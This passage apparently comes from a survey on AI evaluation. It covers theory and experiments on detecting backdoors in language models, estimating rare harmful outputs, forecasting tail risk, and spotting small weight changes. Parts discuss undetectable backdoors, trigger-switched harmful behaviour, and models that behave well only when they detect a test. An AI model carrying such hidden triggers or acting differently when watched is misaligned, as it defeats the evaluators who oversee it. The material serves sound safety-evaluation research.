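The defender has a complete description of the function it receives, but no reference model to compare it with.

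How well the defender can do depends on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that output 1 when a number exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

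If the VC dimension is $d$, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is the larger of $1/2$ and $1 - Cd\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. Detection is therefore reliable only when $\varepsilon$ is small relative to $1/d$.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ hurts a tester who draws random inputs, but it helps a defender who already holds the suspect input, because it leaves the attacker fewer functions to choose from.

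To check a suspect input $x^*$, the defender draws a batch of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and labels them with the function it was given. A batch this small has at least an 80% chance of containing no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. A learning algorithm then uses the batch to predict the label of $x^*$. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's output. With enough votes, the chance of a wrong decision is at most about $15d\varepsilon$, or 0.15% for $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The method relies on the class being simple enough that a function's values elsewhere usually determine its value at $x^*$, so an isolated exception stands out.

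Detection fails when $\varepsilon$ reaches about $1/d$. The attacker can take $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, label them at random, and flip one label. Every labelling was equally likely, so the altered labelling looks no different from an unaltered one.

The random trigger matters just as much. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else, a class with VC dimension 1. If the attacker knew $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it could place the single 1 of $f$ at $x^*$ and the single 1 of $f^*$ at some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, the function would almost always answer 0 on that input, so the defender could only guess which case it was in. In effect, the attacker would have removed a backdoor instead of inserting one. Drawing the trigger after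 $f$ but before $f^*$ prevents this. It also limits what the theorem covers, because a real attacker can choose a phrase that ordinary inputs never contain.

Language models pose two further obstacles. First, the VC dimension of standard neural networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so with ten billion weights the theorem would guarantee reliable detection only for changes that affect far less than one input in ten billion. Second, the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a class with a fast learning algorithm also has a fast defence. But they also show, under cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time defender does appreciably better than guessing against the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Detection is even harder when the defender has no suspect input to examine. Goldwasser and co-authors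 proved in 2022, again under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient procedure can detect, even with full access to the model.

Such changes are easier to defend against in small decision trees. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf $k$ steps below the root receives a share $2^{-k}$ of them, so a change that affects few inputs must involve a deep leaf. Ordinary inputs rarely reach deep leaves in a small tree. The defender can therefore check how deep the suspect input goes, which takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. This defence uses information about how the function computes its answer, which no score computed from outputs does.

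### Estimating failures that no test produced

The sampling limits assume that each test yields only a failure or a success, but a model's probabilities contain more information. Even when a model handles a prompt well, it may still have a measurable chance of giving a harmful answer, and an evaluator can study that chance before any failure occurs.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used 313 harmful requests to measure how much harmful behavior greedy decoding misses in five safety-trained models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

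Ten thousand samples per prompt is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers $x$ from that, and corrected for the difference. If $p$ is the original model's distribution, $q$ the unsafe version's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

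Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.5. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, that answer appears about 250 times. Each appearance is weighted by 0.0002, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the average over all 500 samples is about 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answer at all. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples in their experiments. The method requires access to the model weights and a judge that recognises harm. The judge's verdicts alone aren't enough, because the correction uses both models' probabilities.

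*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which doesn't need an unsafe version. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the partial answers by how close they seem to the rare event, then copies those in thinly populated groups and drops some from crowded ones, without changing any group's total probability weight. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, although poor groups make it noisier.

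Both methods estimate the chance of rare outputs on a prompt that the evaluator already has. They don't search for prompts, and small changes in wording can greatly change that chance. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording.

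### Forecasting from the tail of the test set

To say something about prompts outside the test, an evaluator has to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with what they call the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They transform each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

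$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in the tail the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is roughly a straight line. They fit that line and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 6.5% for the worst of a million. A pass/fail test of 1,000 queries would most likely have shown no failures.

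Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

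In most of these tests, "the behaviour" was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues later applied extreme value theory to their own estimates of harm. They predicted the worst case on unseen rewordings well, but their test set was almost half as large as the set they were predicting.

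The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Even when the distributions match, a test can be too small to include a rare kind of query on which the model behaves differently. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can then be far too low. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the risk that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

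They also point out that no forecaster that sees only common inputs can succeed when the model's behaviour on those inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. A backdoor that works like a switch is one such case. The probability of bad behaviour might be $10^{-12}$ on every ordinary prompt and 0.99 after the trigger, and even the highest scores on ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the jump.

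Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast is accurate, instead of changing the forecaster. In their two main experiments, a game in which a language model guards a password and a simulated world with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. However, the training uses forecast errors on a larger set of inputs, so it is unlikely to help with a trigger that is also missing from that set.

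### Estimating from the model's internals

A trigger might still be detectable in the computation that produces the output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal text. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to be useful.

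Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. They use gradients to search for inputs that produce the target token, then correct the estimate for that search. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal values. The better of these two records the final vector $h$ for many random inputs, splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The other, which is the simplest of the four methods, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

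Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the fitted normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. But importance sampling relies on search, so it fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but anyone can easily estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random. A well-hidden trigger is hard to find in the same way, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in the methods that performed worse.

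Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data and found that the search-based estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated, especially for those tokens. Their method also works on internal vectors, but breaks the rare event into steps. It raises the target token's logit relative to its strongest competitor one level at a time and multiplies the probabilities of passing each level. Thirty levels, each with a probability of one half, would reach a probability of about $10^{-9}$.

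The ranking of the two methods depended on the scoring rule, though both rules were strictly proper. Under the rule that penalized over- and underestimates about equally, the new method scored better on two of the three models and tied on the third. Under the rule that penalized underestimates much more heavily, the old method scored better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm has a reason to prefer the second rule.

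These estimation methods are not close to being usable on deployed systems. The evidence comes from models with at most four layers, tested on random strings of tokens and single-token outputs, and Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than guarantees. For a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. But a random prompt has only about a $10^{-14}$ chance of starting with a given three-token trigger, which is five orders of magnitude below the probability of the rarest events in either study.

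## How strongly each metric responds to small changes in the weights

Most model updates, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data) and compression, shift a model's probabilities at least slightly on almost any test question, without needing a trigger. Whether an evaluator notices depends on how strongly the metric responds to these shifts.

An update moves all the weights, written as one long list $\theta$, a small distance $t$ in some direction $u$, to $\theta+tu$. Logit $i$ then changes by about $t\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is its rate of change in that direction. These rates determine how every metric below responds.

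### Top-1 answers and the margin

Let $m$ be the margin between the two highest logits. If every logit moves by less than $m/2$, the top-1 answer can't change, because the highest logit, initially $z_1$, stays above $z_1-m/2$. Every other logit starts at $z_1-m$ or lower, so it stays below $z_1-m/2$.

The verdict on a question therefore stays constant over a whole range of small updates, and its derivative is zero unless two options are exactly tied. If the logits change at constant rates, the second option overtakes the first at $t=m/(g_2-g_1)$, or never if $g_2\le g_1$. Accuracy on a fixed test stays constant until some question reaches its crossing point, then jumps by $1/N$.

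A larger test makes the steps in accuracy smaller. If the margins on 1,000 questions are spread evenly between 0 and 10 logits, an update that narrows every margin by 0.01 logits flips about one answer. Small updates change accuracy only by flipping answers to questions that were nearly tied, and those flips can cancel out.

### Log-probabilities, log loss and KL divergence

The log-probability of option $i$ is $\ln p_i=z_i-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating gives

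$$\Delta\ln p_i\approx t\,(g_i-\bar g),\qquad \bar g=\sum_k p_k g_k$$

so a single log-probability moves in proportion to the size of the update. Take the earlier question with probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and suppose an update lowers the first logit by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01. The first option's log-probability falls by 0.004, the second's rises by 0.016, and the other two rise by 0.006 each.

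Average log loss behaves differently. If $q$ is the true distribution, expected log loss changes at the rate

$$-\sum_i q_i(g_i-\bar g)=\sum_i(p_i-q_i)\,g_i$$

which is zero when $p=q$. In the example, $0.7\times(-0.004)+0.1\times0.016+0.2\times0.006=0$. A real model doesn't match the truth on every prompt, but if training has reached a minimum of the average loss, gains on some training examples offset losses on others to first order. On a test drawn from different data, the slope is usually not zero.

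KL divergence from the reference model is also flat at first. To find out how it grows, expand each log-probability to second order in $t$:

$$\ln p_i(t)\approx\ln p_i+t\,(g_i-\bar g)-\tfrac12t^2F(u),\qquad F(u)=\sum_i p_i(g_i-\bar g)^2$$

(Curvature in the logits adds one more term to each option, but those terms average to zero under $p$.) The KL divergence is minus the average change in log-probability under the original distribution. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

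$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+tu})\approx\tfrac12\,t^2F(u)$$

$F(u)$, the Fisher information in direction $u$, is the variance of the rates $g_i$ under the model's probabilities, so it is large when the rates differ widely among likely options. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result for a wide family of divergences, with a constant that depends on the divergence and is 1/2 for KL. Total variation distance is an exception, growing in proportion to $t$ because its formula has a kink where the two distributions are equal.

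This table follows the example as the update becomes larger:

| Change in first and second logits | Top-1 answer | Change in second option's log-probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01, +0.01 | Same | +0.016 | 0.000022 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | Same | +0.158 | 0.0023 |
| −1, +1 | Different | +1.32 | 0.28 |

An update ten times as large moves the log-probability about ten times as far and the KL divergence about a hundred times as far.

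Small KL values are a serious problem for an evaluator who has only sampled answers, but not for one who has exact probabilities from both models and can distinguish 0.000022 from zero. With only samples, a test with 5% false alarms and 5% misses needs at least about $10.8/(t^2F)$ of them, which is about 250,000 for the first row and 2,500 for the second. With log-probabilities, a handful of requests can be enough, as long as rounding noise is small compared with 0.016.

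The log-probability of the right answer alone can be a poor choice, though. With two options, it responds at the rate $(1-p_1)(g_1-g_2)$, so at a probability of 0.999 it moves only a thousandth as much as the difference between the logits. The runner-up's log-probability moves almost as much as that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because it doesn't saturate this way. Plain probabilities are even less consistent. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on where it started.

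### Directions in which even log-probabilities hardly move

$F(u)$ is zero when all the likely options' logits change by the same amount. Adding the same constant to every $b_i$ is the simplest example. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

Singular learning theory is the mathematical study of models with this kind of redundancy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes one of the theory's measures, the local learning coefficient. It tracks how fast the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks as the tolerated loss shrinks. Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$. If its loss is $x^2+y^2$, the area with loss below $\delta$ is proportional to $\delta$, and the coefficient is 1. If its loss is $x^2$ and $y$ has no effect, the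 area is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, and the coefficient is 1/2. Two models with similar loss can have very different coefficients.

This redundancy is harmless, since the model computes the same function everywhere. The worrying directions are those that leave the outputs on the tested prompts unchanged but alter the outputs on other prompts. There are many candidates, because a next-token distribution with 49,999 dimensions can respond, to first order, to at most 49,999 independent directions. In a model with eight billion weights, an evaluator would therefore need at least 160,000 separate next-token predictions to detect every direction. The true requirement is higher, because all the weights before the last layer affect a prediction only through the vector $h$, which has a few thousand entries in models of this size.

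Ordinary updates have no reason to stay within the directions that a given test misses. An attacker might.

### Log-probabilities against accuracy in an experiment

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how much the choice of metric matters for realistic updates. They made 58 altered variants of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for 290 variants in all. Some were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps on single conversations. Others had random noise added to their weights or were pruned, which sets some weights to zero.

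Their method uses very little output:

1. Send the prompt "x" to both versions ten times, ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Average each token's log-probability over the ten requests, which reduces the noise from hardware and batching.
3. Average the absolute differences between the two versions over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the twenty responses between the two groups many times, and report a change if few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one.

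They compared this with two other tests. One used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compared accuracy question by question. The other sampled answers of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts and compared the texts. They summarised each test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

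| Test | Overall AUC | Smallest pruning with AUC of at least 0.9 | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $2^{-10}$ of weights (0.1%) | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.878 | $2^{-4}$ (6.25%) | $332 |
| Sampled text | 0.670 | $2^{-1}$ (50%) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The first two tests have similar overall AUCs, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the benchmark includes drastic changes that any method would find, and the gap between the two tests is clearer for small changes. The log-probability test still worked at the lightest pruning in the benchmark, so its detection limit may be below 0.1%. It also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

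Accuracy did better here than you might expect from its zero derivative, partly because the researchers compared the verdicts on each question, so gains and losses couldn't cancel.

All three tests did poorly at detecting LoRA updates. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The researchers attribute the poor results to the small size of the updates. In their smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to match the distance of one ordinary step. This fits the theory that the response is proportional to the distance moved. However, the researchers used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training. Developers usually train LoRA at much higher rates, so LoRA updates may be easier to detect in practice.

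The prompt "x" was unrelated to any of the changes, yet using a 33-token prompt instead raised the AUC by only about 0.01. These kinds of updates evidently affect the whole model. None of the 290 variants was designed to hide a change from the test, so the results don't show that "x" would reveal a backdoor.

High sensitivity also causes false alarms. Moving an unchanged model to different hardware can shift its log-probabilities, and the test can't distinguish this from a change in the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem in a related task, detecting whether a provider has substituted another model. To limit false alarms, it first measures how much outputs vary across legitimate set-ups. Its test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect substitution when another model produced 10% of the responses.

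### Why nearly tied prompts are so sensitive

Only some providers release log-probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows that top-1 output can be an extremely sensitive detector on the right prompts. The derivative of top-1 output is zero except where two tokens tie for most likely, and at a tie even an arbitrarily small change in the weights can switch the output.

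They start from a general result about small changes: the error of the best possible test on sampled tokens depends only on the number of samples multiplied by $t^2F$. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$, so the Fisher information becomes

$$F_T(u)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^{(T)}}(g)$$

where $p^{(T)}$ is the distribution at that temperature. Their theorem describes what happens as $T$ approaches zero.

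- **One token has the highest logit.** The probability of every other token shrinks like $e^{-m/T}$, where $m$ is the margin, and the variance shrinks with it. An exponential shrinks faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so $F_T$ goes to zero.
- **Two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.** They share the probability equally however low the temperature is, so the variance settles at a fixed value while $1/T^2$ grows without limit. $F_T$ goes to infinity unless the update moves all the tied logits at the same rate, which almost no direction does.

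With two tokens and $g_1-g_2=1$, the numbers are:

| Temperature | $F_T$ with a margin of 1 logit | $F_T$ with an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000008 | 100 |

At a temperature of 0.1, detecting an update that shifts the difference between the two logits by 0.1 takes about 45 samples if the logits were tied before the update, and more than 100,000 if they were 1 apart.

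Limited precision creates some exact ties between logits, which should almost never occur if logits were computed as exact real numbers. On nearly tied prompts, the rounding errors described earlier can change the answer.

To find prompts where two tokens are about equally likely, the detection method sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. To check for a change later, it samples each of the five three times and compares the results with the reference. A small change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so the model gives the same token nearly every time. If the two tokens on each prompt were equally likely, an unchanged model would give the same token all three times on a given prompt in a quarter of checks, but on all five prompts in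 only about one check in 1,000.

On nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, the new method reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Comparing text sampled at temperature zero reached only 0.61 at that price, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, the new method's AUC was 0.87. Suitable prompts were uncommon but not hard to find, with 20,000 candidates per model yielding between 105 and 1,182. Chauvin and colleagues also found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 commercial services.

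A prompt that is nearly tied in one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be nearly tied in a different model. So evaluators can't build one standard set of sensitive prompts, and have to search again for each model they monitor.

The method can only detect that a model has changed, since nobody cares which token a model uses to continue the letter "x". Capability benchmarks have the opposite weakness. A question that a model answers correctly by a wide margin is useful evidence of ability but almost no help in detecting a small update.

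### Exact match over long answers

Exact-match scoring can magnify small changes even when no token is close to a tie. If a model samples a 100-token answer and each token independently has probability $s$ of being right, the whole answer is right with probability $s^{100}$.

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all 100 are right |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.97 | 0.05 |
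| 0.95 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.00003 |

When per-token accuracy $s$ falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the exact-match score $s^k$ falls by seven-eighths. In general, a small percentage change in $s$ causes about $k$ times that percentage change in $s^k$. This magnification is useful only while the score is well above zero. If per-token accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the model has become much worse, but its exact-match score is effectively zero before and after.

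Long answers are also sensitive under greedy decoding, because they are more likely to include a position where the top two tokens are nearly tied. If each position independently has a 1% chance of a near-tie, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A small update can change which token is chosen there, and everything after it may then change.

Real errors are not independent, so $s^k$ is only a rough estimate. A model may get most of an answer wrong because it misread the question, or it may recover after a single error.

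### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to an argument about how models gain abilities with scale. In 2022, Wei and co-authors reported that language models acquire some abilities suddenly and unpredictably as they grow, and listed 137 of these "emergent" abilities (*Emergence*, 2025). In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. When they scored the same outputs with continuous metrics, most of the curves became smooth.

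In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove that a thresholded score can jump from 0 to 1 however small the steps in the underlying quantity. In their example, a model's confidence is $1-1/\lambda$ at scale $\lambda$, and the pass mark is 0.9. Between scales 9 and 10, confidence rises by only 0.011, but the result changes from fail to pass. They also show that requiring several fields to be right at once makes an ability seem to appear at a larger scale. If the error rate on each field falls in proportion to $1/\lambda$, their bound on the scale needed to pass is $k$ times higher for an answer with $k$ fields than for an answer with one field.

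Alpay and Alakkad's experiment is weaker evidence. They gave nine language models six problems that each required two correct numbers. Eight models solved none and the ninth solved all six, a jump they attribute to the all-or-nothing scoring. But with partial credit, the eight weaker models still scored no more than 1 out of 6, so most of the jump remained. The nine models also came from different companies and differed in much more than scale.

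Other researchers have found jumps that remain even with a continuous metric. Du and co-authors plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in training in several continuous measures, including KL divergence.

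In 2022, Olsson and co-authors measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. Both are log losses, which have no threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how the difference still changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the models formed the internal circuits that copy earlier patterns. Average loss showed only a small bump over the same period.

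The survey concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. That seems right, so a jump in accuracy is weak evidence of emergence until someone has checked whether the metric produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that precede the jump.

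Separating the questions matters because an average can hide changes that go in opposite directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) rescored several emergent tasks with a version of the Brier score and grouped the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then climbed steadily. When such changes offset each other, the average can look flat until both groups are improving.

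Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split changes in loss along different directions in weight space and grouped the examples whose loss changed in similar ways. They found that, in both arithmetic and English, particular groups improved abruptly at points throughout training when the overall loss curve was smooth. Log loss was sensitive enough to register these breakthroughs, but averaging over all the examples hid them.

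## Retrained models with equal scores and different behaviour

Researchers can measure how much behaviour varies among models with the same test score by training a model several times and changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If two of the resulting models have equal scores but behave differently, the score doesn't determine that behaviour.

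### Underspecification

The term for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on new data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere.

One of their examples is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. Then $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both fit the data. No scoring rule can distinguish the two pairs on early case counts, because they give the same predictions. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population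 will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 5%. Which pair training returns depends on the starting value of $D$.

In a more familiar kind of failure, every model learns the same misleading pattern from the data. For example, a model trained on photographs of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Retraining that model with a new seed would not fix the problem, whereas a new seed changes the failure when the training procedure is underspecified.

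D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger pretrained classifier, and repeated only its final stage of training 30 times. They ran stress tests on the models, using inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. These inputs were altered versions of the test photographs, along with photographs from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

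| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy between seeds was over 20 times larger on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones. Even on the ordinary test, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 16% of the photographs on average, but those differences almost cancelled out in the accuracy scores.

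Another case used BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which the context settles the answer, and measured how much a model's probabilities shifted when the pronoun changed from "he" to "she". The researchers correlated these shifts with the share of women in each profession mentioned. A model unaffected by gender would have a correlation near zero, but the 100 models ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and their correlations were almost unrelated to their accuracy. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so differences that arose in pretraining persisted after fine-tuning.

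A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had found an even wider spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but many copies had learned to answer "follows" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

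According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies that did relatively well on such sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, surrounded by settings with higher loss. The two groups had therefore found different solutions to the training task, rather than noisy versions of the same one.

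### Seed studies of recent language models

Models newer than BERT and ResNet-50 show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a language model adapted to transcribe speech. The word error rates of the six resulting models differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A model's error rate on the first test did not predict its error rate on the second. For three training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

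The largest public set of pretraining runs in these studies is the one that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released. It covers five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

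$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two models chose the same option only about 62.5% of the time. Models this small guess on many questions, though, and their guesses match mostly by chance. Stronger models probably choose the same option more often.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) measured disagreement between versions of a more accurate model, RoBERTa-large from 2019, fine-tuned with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Pairs of versions gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. Both versions were right on 82.4% of the questions, and each alone was right on about another 2.6%, so these differences cancel out in the average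 accuracy.

Some differences between seeds concern safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several small models, each fine-tuned five times on the same data. All the fine-tuned versions were more harmful than the originals, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Only someone who didn't test for harmfulness directly would miss this difference.

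### Predictive multiplicity

Random seeds show how much some models with similar scores differ. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, ask how much they could differ. They start with a baseline model $h_0$ and consider all the models of the same type whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. A problem has predictive multiplicity if any of these competing models gives a different prediction from $h_0$ on some case in the data. They measure its severity in two ways:

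- **Ambiguity** is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with $h_0$.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of cases on which any single competing model disagrees with $h_0$. For yes/no questions, this is the highest possible flip rate.

Their small example has 100 cases, 25 for each combination of two yes/no features. The right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. The models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer "yes" above a threshold. None can represent this pattern perfectly, and four of them tie for best:

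| First feature, second feature | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
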